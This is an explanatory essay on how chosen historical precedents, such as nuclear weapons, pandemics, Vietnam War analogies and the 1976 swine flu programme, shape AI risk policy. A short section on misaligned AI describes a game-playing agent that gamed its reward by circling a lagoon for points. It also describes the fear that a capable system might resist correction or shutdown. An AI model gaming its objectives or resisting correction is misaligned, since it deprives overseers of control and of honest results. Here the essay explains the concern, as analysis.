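# How the choice of historical precedent shapes policy on AI risk

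## What it means to choose a precedent for AI risk

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), a precedent is an earlier danger or technology from which people draw a lesson about how to govern AI. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example, but people also cite pandemics, aircraft, medicines, electricity and the internet. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed in May 2023, says that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with large-scale dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems.

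Read literally, the sentence compares only how much the risks matter, but each comparison suggests a different answer to what governments should do. The institutions that guard against nuclear war work mostly on governments, because a government has to give the order to launch. They rely on treaties, inspectors, hotlines between capitals and the threat of retaliation. A pandemic can start without anyone ordering it, when a pathogen passes from an animal to a person or escapes from a laboratory, and the defences are disease surveillance, containment rules, vaccine stocks and emergency plans.

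Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, divided the lessons in much this way in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He used pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19, to argue for setting up institutions early, and nuclear war to argue for cooperation between states. The release's headline mentioned only nuclear war. The pairing is still in use. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before.

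Critics objected to the nuclear half of the sentence within a year or so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* (2024) argues that picturing a sudden thermonuclear exchange encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because that disturbance would spread through global systems in uncertain and complicated ways. Both comparisons are nuclear, but the second shifts attention from preventing a single event to studying how damage spreads. Someone who thinks about AI risk this way may decide that AI-written disinformation is already an early part of the damage.

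### The formula behind a historical analogy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied American decisions on the Vietnam War in *Analogies at War* (1992), wrote this kind of reasoning as a formula, AX:BX::AY:BY. A is the earlier case and B the present one. The two share a property X. The earlier case also had a property Y, and the reasoner infers that the present case will have Y as well. A common version for AI runs as follows:

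- A: nuclear weapons
- B: AI
- X: catastrophic if things go wrong, and dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends
- Y: international inspection can contain it

Many people reason that inspection can contain AI because it contained nuclear technology, which was also catastrophic and dual-use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The usual justification for the comparison in these works is that both technologies are dual-use and could cause harm on a similar scale. The institution they discuss most often as a model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

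The inference depends on a premise that the formula leaves out, that X contributed to Y. Here the link is weak. The prospect of catastrophe explains why governments wanted inspection, but not why inspectors were able to do the job. That has more to do with uranium and plutonium being physical, scarce and detectable, and X includes none of those properties. Many of the works in Hatz's review make the corresponding objection about AI, that software is intangible and changes fast. A difference that breaks the inference from the earlier case to AI is a disanalogy. Other differences may be harmless, depending on the lesson being drawn. For example, private companies lead in AI, whereas states led in nuclear weapons. That difference matters a good deal to someone deciding who has to take part in negotiations, but less to someone designing a sensor.

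The precedent may also lack the feature attributed to it. Hatz notes that scholars who examine the IAEA as a model often focus on its trouble with enforcement.

People who agree on comparing AI to nuclear technology can still disagree about policy. Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The commission and Wright start from the same technology as the advocates of inspection, but the lesson they take from it is a race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has drawn two further lessons. He and colleagues have argued for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, according to AI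 Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. He has also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). Choosing a precedent therefore means choosing a technology, an episode in its history and a feature of that episode to apply to AI, and people who say that AI is like nuclear weapons have often chosen only the technology.

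Hatz argues that critics who list differences between the two fields overlook much of the comparison's purpose. In the works reviewed, authors also use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what fails, and to make radical proposals discussable, and Hatz holds that none of these uses needs a close likeness. That seems right for borrowing concepts and making radical proposals discussable, but less clearly right for learning from failures. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Treating this failure as a warning about AI treaties applies Khong's formula again, with "rivals refused it" as Y, and the warning holds only if today's rivals would refuse for the same reason.

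### Metaphors, reference classes and the outside view

An analogy in this sense differs from a metaphor. In *AI is Like…* (2023), published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas cites a definition of metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common, and of analogy as a comparison that helps to predict or explain. Maas then uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them in similar ways. The distinction is worth keeping for precedents because historians can check, for example, whether inspection contained nuclear weapons, and why. Calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that repeats patterns without understanding) expresses an attitude, and perhaps a theory of how the model works, but makes no claim about history.

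A reference class is the set of past cases that a person uses to predict a new one. Psychologists call this method the outside view. Daniel Kahneman gives the standard illustration in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each of them privately guessed that the work would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked the curriculum expert among them how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The outcomes of similar projects alone gave a better forecast than the team's guesses, which were based on its own plan and its progress so far.

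An analogy relies on one earlier case and a reason to expect it to repeat, while the outside view relies on how often something happened across many cases. But any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency can differ from one class to another, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined statistics showing that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Both figures are correct, but they support opposite answers to whether a consumptive Englishman should go.

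Like the consumptive Englishman, AI belongs to more than one class. It is a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity, which spread through the whole economy. Nobody has come close to wiping out humanity with one of those, and governments have mostly regulated particular uses as problems appeared. Many people also place AI among technologies that could kill on a vast scale, and governments have treated the older members of that class as exceptional, with secrecy, export controls and treaties. The argument in AI Frontiers is largely that AI is a general-purpose technology, so policy modelled on nuclear control starts from the wrong class.

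Narrowing the reference class to cases that closely resemble AI leaves fewer cases to count. Hatz lists the "n=1 problem" among the limits of reasoning from nuclear history, because there was only one nuclear age and a sample of one can't show how often such an age ends well. With a single case, the outside view is again just an analogy. The frequency of extinction is even harder to estimate. No past technology has destroyed humanity, but we would find the same even if several had come very close, since only survivors can examine the record.

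### Misaligned AI and misuse by people

The "risk of extinction from AI" in the 2023 statement could come about in more than one way, and a precedent that suits one may not suit another. The simpler case is misuse, where a person does harm with a system that works as designed. According to Gibbons, the harm from AI comes after a model's release, when people use it for malicious ends at scale, for example to develop biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure.

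A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train a system rather than writing out its goals. They adjust it repeatedly so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and it may learn to score well in a way nobody wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. The fear is that a much more capable system might pursue an unintended goal competently in the real world, and might resist correction because it could not reach the goal if its operators changed it or switched it off.

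Maas lists the use of AI by malicious actors and catastrophe from misaligned systems under separate headings. The separation matters for precedents because measures against misuse generally aim to keep something dangerous away from people who would abuse it. A responsible company that keeps terrorists away from its models could still train a model whose goals it has misjudged, and restricting access would not prevent that. The two dangers can overlap, for example if a thief steals a misaligned model. But deliberately building a destructive system is misuse, however autonomous the system is.

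In the formula above, X was "catastrophic and dual-use". Both terms apply whether the threat is a person or the AI system itself, so someone can fill in every variable without deciding which threat they mean.

### Fifty-five analogies and four families of precedent

Maas catalogues 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) or what it does to the world (a pollutant, a revolution). Each analogy draws attention to some policy questions at the expense of others. People who see AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons focus on proliferation and races between states, while those who compare it to electricity focus on productivity and who gains from it.

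Maas describes how comparisons like these affect a technology at five stages. The first is invention. Describing an electric car as a "computer on wheels" seems to have kept engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The second is the study of the technology's consequences. Lawyers, for example, engaged more readily with software because they could treat code as something like a legal text. The third is the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but this approach has worked less well against "killer robots". The fourth is the choice of policy instruments. An official who regards AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. The fifth is the work of legislatures and courts. An American judge who likens a chatbot to a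 search engine might give its maker some of the protection that websites have for what their users post, but a judge who regards the chatbot as producing its own content would not. These examples come from other scholars' work, and most of them do not separate the effect of a comparison from the interests of the people who favoured it.

Few of the 55 analogies are precedents in the sense used here; an alien or a brain, for example, has no regulatory history to learn from. Conversely, pandemics and aviation have no entries of their own in the catalogue, although people have proposed copying working institutions from both fields. Most precedents with a policy record fall into four families. Khong's account of how decision-makers use analogies applies to all of them, as do the tests scholars have proposed for telling a good precedent from a bad one.

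Nuclear precedents offer models for state projects, inspection and deterrence. Pandemic precedents offer models for laboratory containment, surveillance and emergency response. Gibbons judges that the nuclear precedents have "won out" over their competitors. This fairly describes political rhetoric, but legislation can differ, and Hatz points out that the European Union's AI Act draws on product-safety law.

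The safety-industry family covers aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations, whose makers or operators must convince a regulator that they are safe. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, invoked it before the Security Council on 24 November 2026, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had earlier proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. The IAEA checks on states, while aviation regulators check on manufacturers, so the newer comparison shifts the focus from states to companies. Guterres still included states, calling in the same speech for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

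The ordinary-technology family consists of electricity, the internet and encryption. Advocates of these precedents tend to doubt the starting point of the other three families, that AI itself is the right thing to contain or license. They would rather have governments regulate what people do with it.

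## How policymakers reason from precedents and where they go wrong

Khong's formula handles one inference at a time, but a policymaker who adopts a precedent tends to accept a whole set of inferences together. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, sorts them into six "diagnostic tasks". A precedent helps a decision-maker to:

- define the situation
- assess the stakes
- find a response
- predict whether that response will succeed
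- judge whether it is morally right
- anticipate its dangers

A precedent can be good for some of these tasks and useless for others. Nuclear weapons, for example, may help an official see the stakes of AI clearly without giving any reason to think inspection would work. Khong developed the scheme to explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965, and especially why it fought the way it did.

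### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

By the summer of 1965, US-backed South Vietnam was close to defeat by the Viet Cong, communist insurgents whom North Vietnam supplied with men and weapons. On 7 June the American commander there, General William Westmoreland, asked Washington to more than double his troops, as Herring (2015) recounts in *The War Bells Have Rung*, a study of President Lyndon Johnson's taped telephone calls. Johnson took seven weeks to decide.

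Three precedents mattered most in the debate, according to Khong. In the Korean War of 1950–53, American-led forces had saved South Korea from a communist invasion. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and they were at war with him a year later. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists had overrun a French garrison, after which France gave up its colonial war in Indochina. Someone who took each precedent seriously would have approached the six tasks roughly like this:

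| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Communist North attacks a separate South | Aggressor tests whether great powers will resist | Nationalist revolt against a foreign power |
| Stakes | High: further communist attacks elsewhere | Extreme: another world war | Limited: France lost and recovered |
| Response | Send American troops | Stand firm at once | Negotiate and leave |
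| Chance of success | Good: South Korea survived | Good, if early enough | Poor |
| Morality | Right to defend a victim | Wrong to give in | Doubtful: looks like a colonial war |
| Dangers | China joins in if the North is threatened | Delay makes the war bigger | Stalemate and humiliation |

The precedents of Munich and Korea both supported fighting, so either could explain why Johnson refused to withdraw, but they have different implications for how to fight. In late July Johnson listed five options for his National Security Council: bomb the North with the full force of the Strategic Air Command, withdraw, carry on with the forces already there, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or give the commanders the men they asked for with as little drama as possible. He chose the last. Munich gives no reason to prefer that option and, if anything, supports using the greatest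 force as early as possible.

Khong's main claim for the Korean precedent is that it explains both why the United States intervened in Vietnam and why it limited the war. In the autumn of 1950 General Douglas MacArthur pushed north towards the Yalu river, the border with China, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Anyone with that in mind would send soldiers to defend South Vietnam, but would increase the bombing of the North gradually and would not invade it.

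MacArthur had himself been reasoning from Munich. When his superiors told him that China might enter the war, he protested that stopping short of the Yalu would appease the Chinese as Britain had appeased Hitler. The lesson of Munich thus helped cause the disaster in Korea, from which the next generation drew its own lesson.

Korea could also support the opposite policy. An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation describes Korea as a quagmire to avoid in the 1965 debate. Khong describes its main influence differently, but one official did use it that way. According to the State Department's record of a White House meeting on 21 July (Office of the Historian, *Notes of Meeting*), Under Secretary of State George Ball showed Johnson a chart of Korean War casualties against public support for that war. Ball expected rising casualties in Vietnam to increase the pressure to attack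 the North directly. Officials could agree that Korea was relevant and still give different advice, depending on whether they remembered South Korea's survival or the war's losses.

### Why Ball's precedent failed

Ball was the senior adviser who argued for withdrawal, and his preferred precedent, the French defeat, now looks the best of the three, since the United States lost the war and more than 58,000 Americans died in it. He came to the comparison early. *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007) traces his knowledge of the French war to the legal work that often took him to Paris after the Second World War. In November 1961 he told President Kennedy that sending combat troops would put 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy replied that he was "crazier than Hell", but about 385,000 were there by the end of 1966.

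In October 1964 Ball finished a 67-page memorandum, part of which argued that Korea was a poor precedent for Vietnam. In Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, alongside troops from many allies. It had defended a fairly stable government against an army that had openly crossed a border. In South Vietnam governments kept falling, and much of the enemy was local. These differences should have counted because they bear on why the Korean intervention worked. But the memorandum did not persuade Ball's colleagues. He recalled that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, treated it "like a poisonous snake".

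On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, signed a memorandum on whether France's experience in Vietnam was a useful analogy for the American war. Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) reproduces the text. Bundy concluded that the similarities were superficial. He argued that France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule, with a divided public and unstable governments at home. The United States had come at the request of successive South Vietnamese governments, and 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

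Bundy's analysis is careful by the standards of these debates, but it goes wrong by comparing France at the end of its war with the United States near the beginning. He argued against the analogy on the grounds that France had been fighting for seven years and that neither side in the new war had yet used its full power. Ball's argument was about what years of fighting would do. By August 1968, a majority of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake. A difference that will disappear if the precedent is a good one is a poor reason to reject that precedent.

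Bundy's figures were also less reassuring than his conclusion. France and its local allies had fielded 470,000 men against 350,000 and were losing. The United States and South Vietnam had 320,000 against perhaps 194,000, but the Viet Cong had a North Vietnamese army of more than 300,000 behind them.

At the July meeting Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid big battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. McNamara added that if they did not fight in large units, the South Vietnamese army would have a chance to win back territory. By this reasoning, whatever the Viet Cong did would count as progress. Khong argues that people who already see a situation through one precedent interpret new information to fit it, so evidence for a rival precedent has little effect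 on them.

Ball's own conduct weakened his argument against the war. White shows that Ball opposed the war only intermittently. He helped draft the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of August 1964, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force, and he raised no objection in February 1965 when Johnson approved sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Johnson had also asked him to act as an in-house critic, which made it easy to hear his objections and then ignore them.

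Psychology and office politics do not fully explain why the French precedent failed to persuade Johnson to withdraw. The precedent was strongest on whether the war could succeed, which Johnson already doubted. Herring finds "not a word of optimism" from him in the recorded calls of those weeks, and he told McNamara in June that nobody thought 150,000 troops would end the war. He stayed because he feared the consequences of leaving, and the French failure could not settle how serious those would be. When he asked Ball whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger, Ball said it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to lose to guerrillas. Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge then compared withdrawal to "our indolence at Munich" and spoke of a third world war. Johnson described the same fear as his own in his memoirs, excerpted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit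 Troops (1965)*.

### Whether precedents cause decisions or justify them

All this assumes that the precedents influenced the decisions. Sceptics think that leaders decide on other grounds and then look for historical examples to support their choice. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had served in Kennedy's White House, argued that the past is varied enough to supply an example for anybody's policy.

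Plenty of evidence fits this view. Brands and Suri, in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*, describe the 2009 debate over Afghanistan, when officials in the Obama White House who doubted the case for more troops were reading a book about the folly of gradual escalation in Vietnam. The Pentagon's favourite was another book on the war, which argued that the army had learned to fight insurgents and might have rescued the outcome if support at home had held. Both groups found in Vietnam roughly what they already thought. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, goes further, claiming that analogies have increasingly served to justify ideological positions since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mumford's examples include the comparison of Saddam Hussein with Hitler and, from opponents of the Iraq war, of Iraq with Vietnam.

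Even Ball fits the pattern to some extent. White notes that Ball believed on general grounds that American policy should concentrate on Europe, so he may have been looking for reasons to stay out of Asia before he thought about France.

One of Khong's two replies is that officials used these precedents in classified memoranda and closed meetings, where they had no public to win over. This carries some weight, since it would have been strange for Bundy to write his memorandum if everyone regarded the French analogy as mere rhetoric. Mumford's own article contains another example: the day after the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush complained that his advisers were all thinking of the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. But officials also use precedents to persuade their colleagues, and Lodge was plainly trying to win an argument when he brought up Munich in front of the president.

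Khong's other reply is that the lessons of Korea match the details of the policy. A general commitment to containing communism explains why Johnson intervened, but it is compatible with several ways of intervening. The lessons of Korea point to the one he chose. Khong argues that there would be no reason for such a close match if officials had only been using Korea to justify a decision they had already made.

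The match is good but not perfect. McNamara recommended calling up 235,000 reservists and Johnson refused, although President Truman had called up reserves for Korea. Domestic politics explains the refusal better, because Johnson was trying to get his Great Society social legislation through Congress and wanted the war to attract as little attention as possible. Herring reports that Johnson was looking for a middle way from the start, which is also what one would expect of a politician caught between hawks and doves. The Korean precedent should also have made him more hopeful than he was. On this evidence, Korea probably shaped how officials thought about China and about limits on the war, but its influence on the decision to fight is much harder to separate from Johnson's fear of looking weak. Historians cannot rerun 1965 without the Korean War, so some researchers have turned to experiments.

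### How precedents get chosen

Khong thinks that analogies matter and that officials use them badly. The standard works on their misuse are older. The historian Ernest May, in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), examined American decisions from the Second World War to Vietnam and found that analogies had nearly always misled the people who used them. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), looked for the psychological causes of this misuse.

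May's basic complaint was that officials rely on the first case that comes to mind and don't look for a second. In 1975 Cambodian forces captured an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Ford and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, immediately thought of the *Pueblo*, a navy ship. North Korea had seized it in 1968 and held its crew for eleven months. To avoid another long negotiation, they sent in the marines. Cambodia released the crew while the operation was under way, and more servicemen died in the operation than there were sailors to rescue.

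Which precedent policymakers think of first depends a lot on their own lives. Jervis found that people draw on events they experienced themselves, events that shaped their generation as it came of age, and the last war. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia when North Korea attacked. Deng Xiaoping, who lost his offices in the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, reportedly told colleagues in 1989 that the student protesters were the same sort of people as those who had caused that chaos. The oddest example in Khong's book is Woodrow Wilson, who worried during the First World War that disputes over shipping would lead to war with Britain, as they had in 1812. He thought of that precedent partly because he and James Madison were the only Princeton men to have become president.

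Ball came to his precedent the same way, through clients in Paris. Personal familiarity with a case is not evidence that it is a good precedent or a bad one. Recent experience may also have influenced the 2023 statement on AI risk, which listed pandemics alongside nuclear war three years after COVID-19 emerged.

Psychologists call this first tendency the availability heuristic. A related habit, "representativeness", is judging that two things belong together because they look alike. Khong blames representativeness for officials' preference for precedents with surface similarity, meaning shared vivid features that do not explain why a policy worked. Structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations that made the policy work or fail. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries with a communist North and a non-communist South, and they looked strikingly alike on a map. But South Korea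 is on a peninsula and has one short land border, while men and supplies could reach South Vietnam through hundreds of miles of jungle in Laos and Cambodia.

People also tend to remember what happened better than why. Jervis thought this especially true of successes, which lead people to repeat a policy without asking whether it caused the success. Failures can mislead in the same way. British and French leaders concluded from 1914 that rigid diplomacy and overreaction cause wars, and in the 1930s they were conciliatory towards Germany. Many Americans concluded that bankers, arms dealers and British propaganda had tricked them into the First World War, and Congress passed four neutrality acts between 1935 and 1939. Both lessons had some basis in the earlier war, but the people who drew them did not allow for a government that wanted a new one.

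Once policymakers have adopted a precedent, contrary evidence does little to change their minds. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them made-up scores and then admitted it. Students given high scores still rated themselves better at the task than students given low ones. Presumably they had already thought of reasons for their scores and still believed those reasons after the correction. McNamara's answer to Ball about enemy tactics looks similar, though McNamara had recommended the war and so had motives for keeping his view that the students lacked.

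Britain made most of these mistakes in a single decision during the Suez crisis of 1956. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a largely British- and French-owned company had run. Anthony Eden, Britain's prime minister, had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 in a dispute over the appeasement of Mussolini, and had been proved right about the dictators. He wrote to President Eisenhower that the seizure was "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" to drive the West out of the Arab countries, and compared it with Hitler's early moves.

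Khong puts Eden's letter into the AX:BX::AY:BY formula. A is Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland in 1936, B is Nasser's seizure of the canal, X is their shared role as opening moves in a larger plot, and Y is the aggression that followed. X is supposed to be an observable similarity, but nobody had observed a plot, so Eden's premise already assumed his conclusion. He also told Eisenhower that the argument for waiting until Nasser revealed his intentions was the same one that had prevailed in 1936, so the analogy gave him a reason not to collect the evidence that might have tested it.

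Eisenhower did not accept the comparison, and worried more about the imperial habits of Britain and France. When those two countries attacked Egypt together with Israel, American pressure forced them to withdraw, and Eden resigned within weeks. Mumford treats the letter as an attempt to sell a war to a reluctant ally, while Khong treats it as evidence of what Eden believed. It could easily be both, and Eden's history makes it likely that he meant what he wrote.

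### The swine flu programme of 1976

A case from public health is closer to the problems of AI policy, because officials were preparing for a catastrophe that might never come and had to rely on experts who were unsure. In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through the army base at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the incoming health secretary, reconstructs what followed.

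The precedent was the influenza of 1918, which experts believed a swine-type virus had caused. It was then estimated to have killed 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States, including many healthy young adults, some of them soldiers. The Fort Dix virus seemed to pass between people, and nobody under fifty was likely to have specific antibodies to it. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading specialists assumed that such a change always brought a pandemic. One of them had just used three dates to argue in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and that another was due soon.

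None of this showed that the virus was as deadly as that of 1918. Laboratories had no way to measure virulence, and Neustadt and Fineberg report that nobody at the Center knew of a reason to expect another killer. A similar virus had apparently circulated through the 1920s without killing on that scale, and antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia responsible for many of the deaths in 1918. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were more recent, had followed the same sort of change in the virus, and had been far milder, but 1918 was the pandemic people feared.

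As officials passed the comparison with 1918 up through the government, they dropped the doubts about it. In March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the projections were for a million American deaths that year. That number seems to be the 1918 death toll, scaled up because the population had doubled. Later that month President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

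The plan was to inoculate everyone before December. Disputes over liability for injuries and difficulty settling children's doses delayed the start until 1 October. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any previous flu season. The pandemic never came, and later estimates put the excess cases of the syndrome at about one per 100,000 vaccinations.

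Neustadt and Fineberg do not call the decision foolish, and insurance against a small chance of mass death can be worth buying even if the disaster doesn't happen. They criticize, among other things, overconfidence in theories built on meagre evidence and "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". The government could have made the vaccine without immediately committing to inject everyone. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the committee that advised on vaccines, urged his colleagues to consider stockpiling it until there was clear evidence of a pandemic. He also asked what evidence would change their minds, but he was a quiet man and did not press the point. Neustadt and May later turned his question into a general test for analogies.

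Of Khong's tasks, the 1918 precedent helped officials define the situation and estimate the stakes. But there was no flu vaccine in 1918, so it could not show whether a mass vaccination campaign would run on time, who would pay for injuries or how often the vaccine would cause harm. Those problems caused the programme to fail. Comparing AI with nuclear war leaves a similar gap.

Interests also played a part. Neustadt and Fineberg list "preexisting personal agendas" among the causes, and influenza specialists in public health had long wanted the disease to have the standing of polio or measles. They sincerely feared a repeat of 1918, but the comparison was also useful to them in seeking that standing.

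### When precedents helped

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to destroy them with an air strike. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how European governments stumbled into war in 1914, and was afraid of doing the same. He also did not want the world to see an air strike as a Pearl Harbor in reverse, with the United States striking without warning. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

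Khong presents Kennedy's use of analogies in the Cuban missile crisis as an exception to their generally poor record. One difference was the range of precedents raised. General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich, so the president had to weigh the danger of weakness against the danger of blundering into war. Kennedy also used 1914 and Pearl Harbor to see what could go wrong with an air strike, practically in the first case and morally in the second, rather than to predict that a blockade would succeed. Helpful analogies may also be more common than the literature suggests, since scholars write more about disasters than about decisions that nobody had cause to regret.

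The crisis ended well, but that alone does not make these good analogies, and Jervis criticised this kind of reasoning from outcomes. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson thought the Pearl Harbor comparison was false because Washington had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and he had a point. The better argument for relying on 1914 is that it favoured a policy Kennedy could change if he had misjudged the likeness. He could still have ordered the air strike a few days later, although the missiles might by then have been ready to fire, but he could not have undone a strike.

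## The nuclear precedent: state projects, inspection and deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes about the strongest case there is for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It uses the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for AI, citing it to show how close two governments came to nuclear war, and partly credits the fear of retaliation with preventing such a war since.

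Part of that case is about timing. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and twelve years later an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is at a similar stage, with Hinton and Bengio worrying about their work as Robert Oppenheimer came to worry about his. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also dismissed many ideas that never worked.

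The position AI could put governments in is a better reason to compare it with nuclear weapons than the number of people who might die. A state without nuclear weapons is vulnerable to a rival that has them, so each state has a reason to keep developing them even if all would be safer stopping, and no higher authority can make them stop. Electricity changed the world at least as much as the bomb did, but no government had to fear that a neighbour would electrify first and then dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to put governments in the same position as nuclear weapons did, with the added danger that the winner loses control of it.

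It is a similarity between problems, however, and governments tried several incompatible solutions to the nuclear one. Researchers have looked for lessons in nearly all of them. Hatz sorts the works in her review into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, mostly the 1940s
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements
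- domestic safety regulation, which draws on nuclear power stations and resembles the rules for aircraft and medicines

The earlier works tend to study the 1940s, while the later ones tend to study the treaties and regulators that followed. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant episode changes before researchers have finished studying the last one. Her defence of loose comparisons does not cover transferring a policy directly, which is what most of the proposals that governments hear would do.

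### The Manhattan Project

In 2024, the US-China commission recommended an AI Manhattan Project, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as Gibbons quotes it. The secretary of the Department of Energy spoke of "Manhattan Project 2", and the department has also posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States will win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

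The Manhattan Project took about three years. Physicists already understood fission well enough to know roughly what they needed, and the hardest part was making enough enriched uranium and plutonium, which required plants the size of towns. Only a government would pay for these plants, since no one else wanted what they made.

AI companies have plenty of customers and money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington that February. It puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Several participants complained that the Manhattan comparison hides the most important fact about AI, which is that the US government is not the main builder and cannot manage the problem through central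 secrecy. A state project could still bring benefits such as better security or an end to competition between American companies, but these are reasons for nationalising an industry, and there is little to learn about that from the 1940s.

Secrecy did not work well even for the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that an AI project's main ideas would leak at a similar rate even under security like that of Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, and the leader would have little time to work on safety before using its system. A spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only a design, and Soviet engineers still had to produce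 the plutonium.

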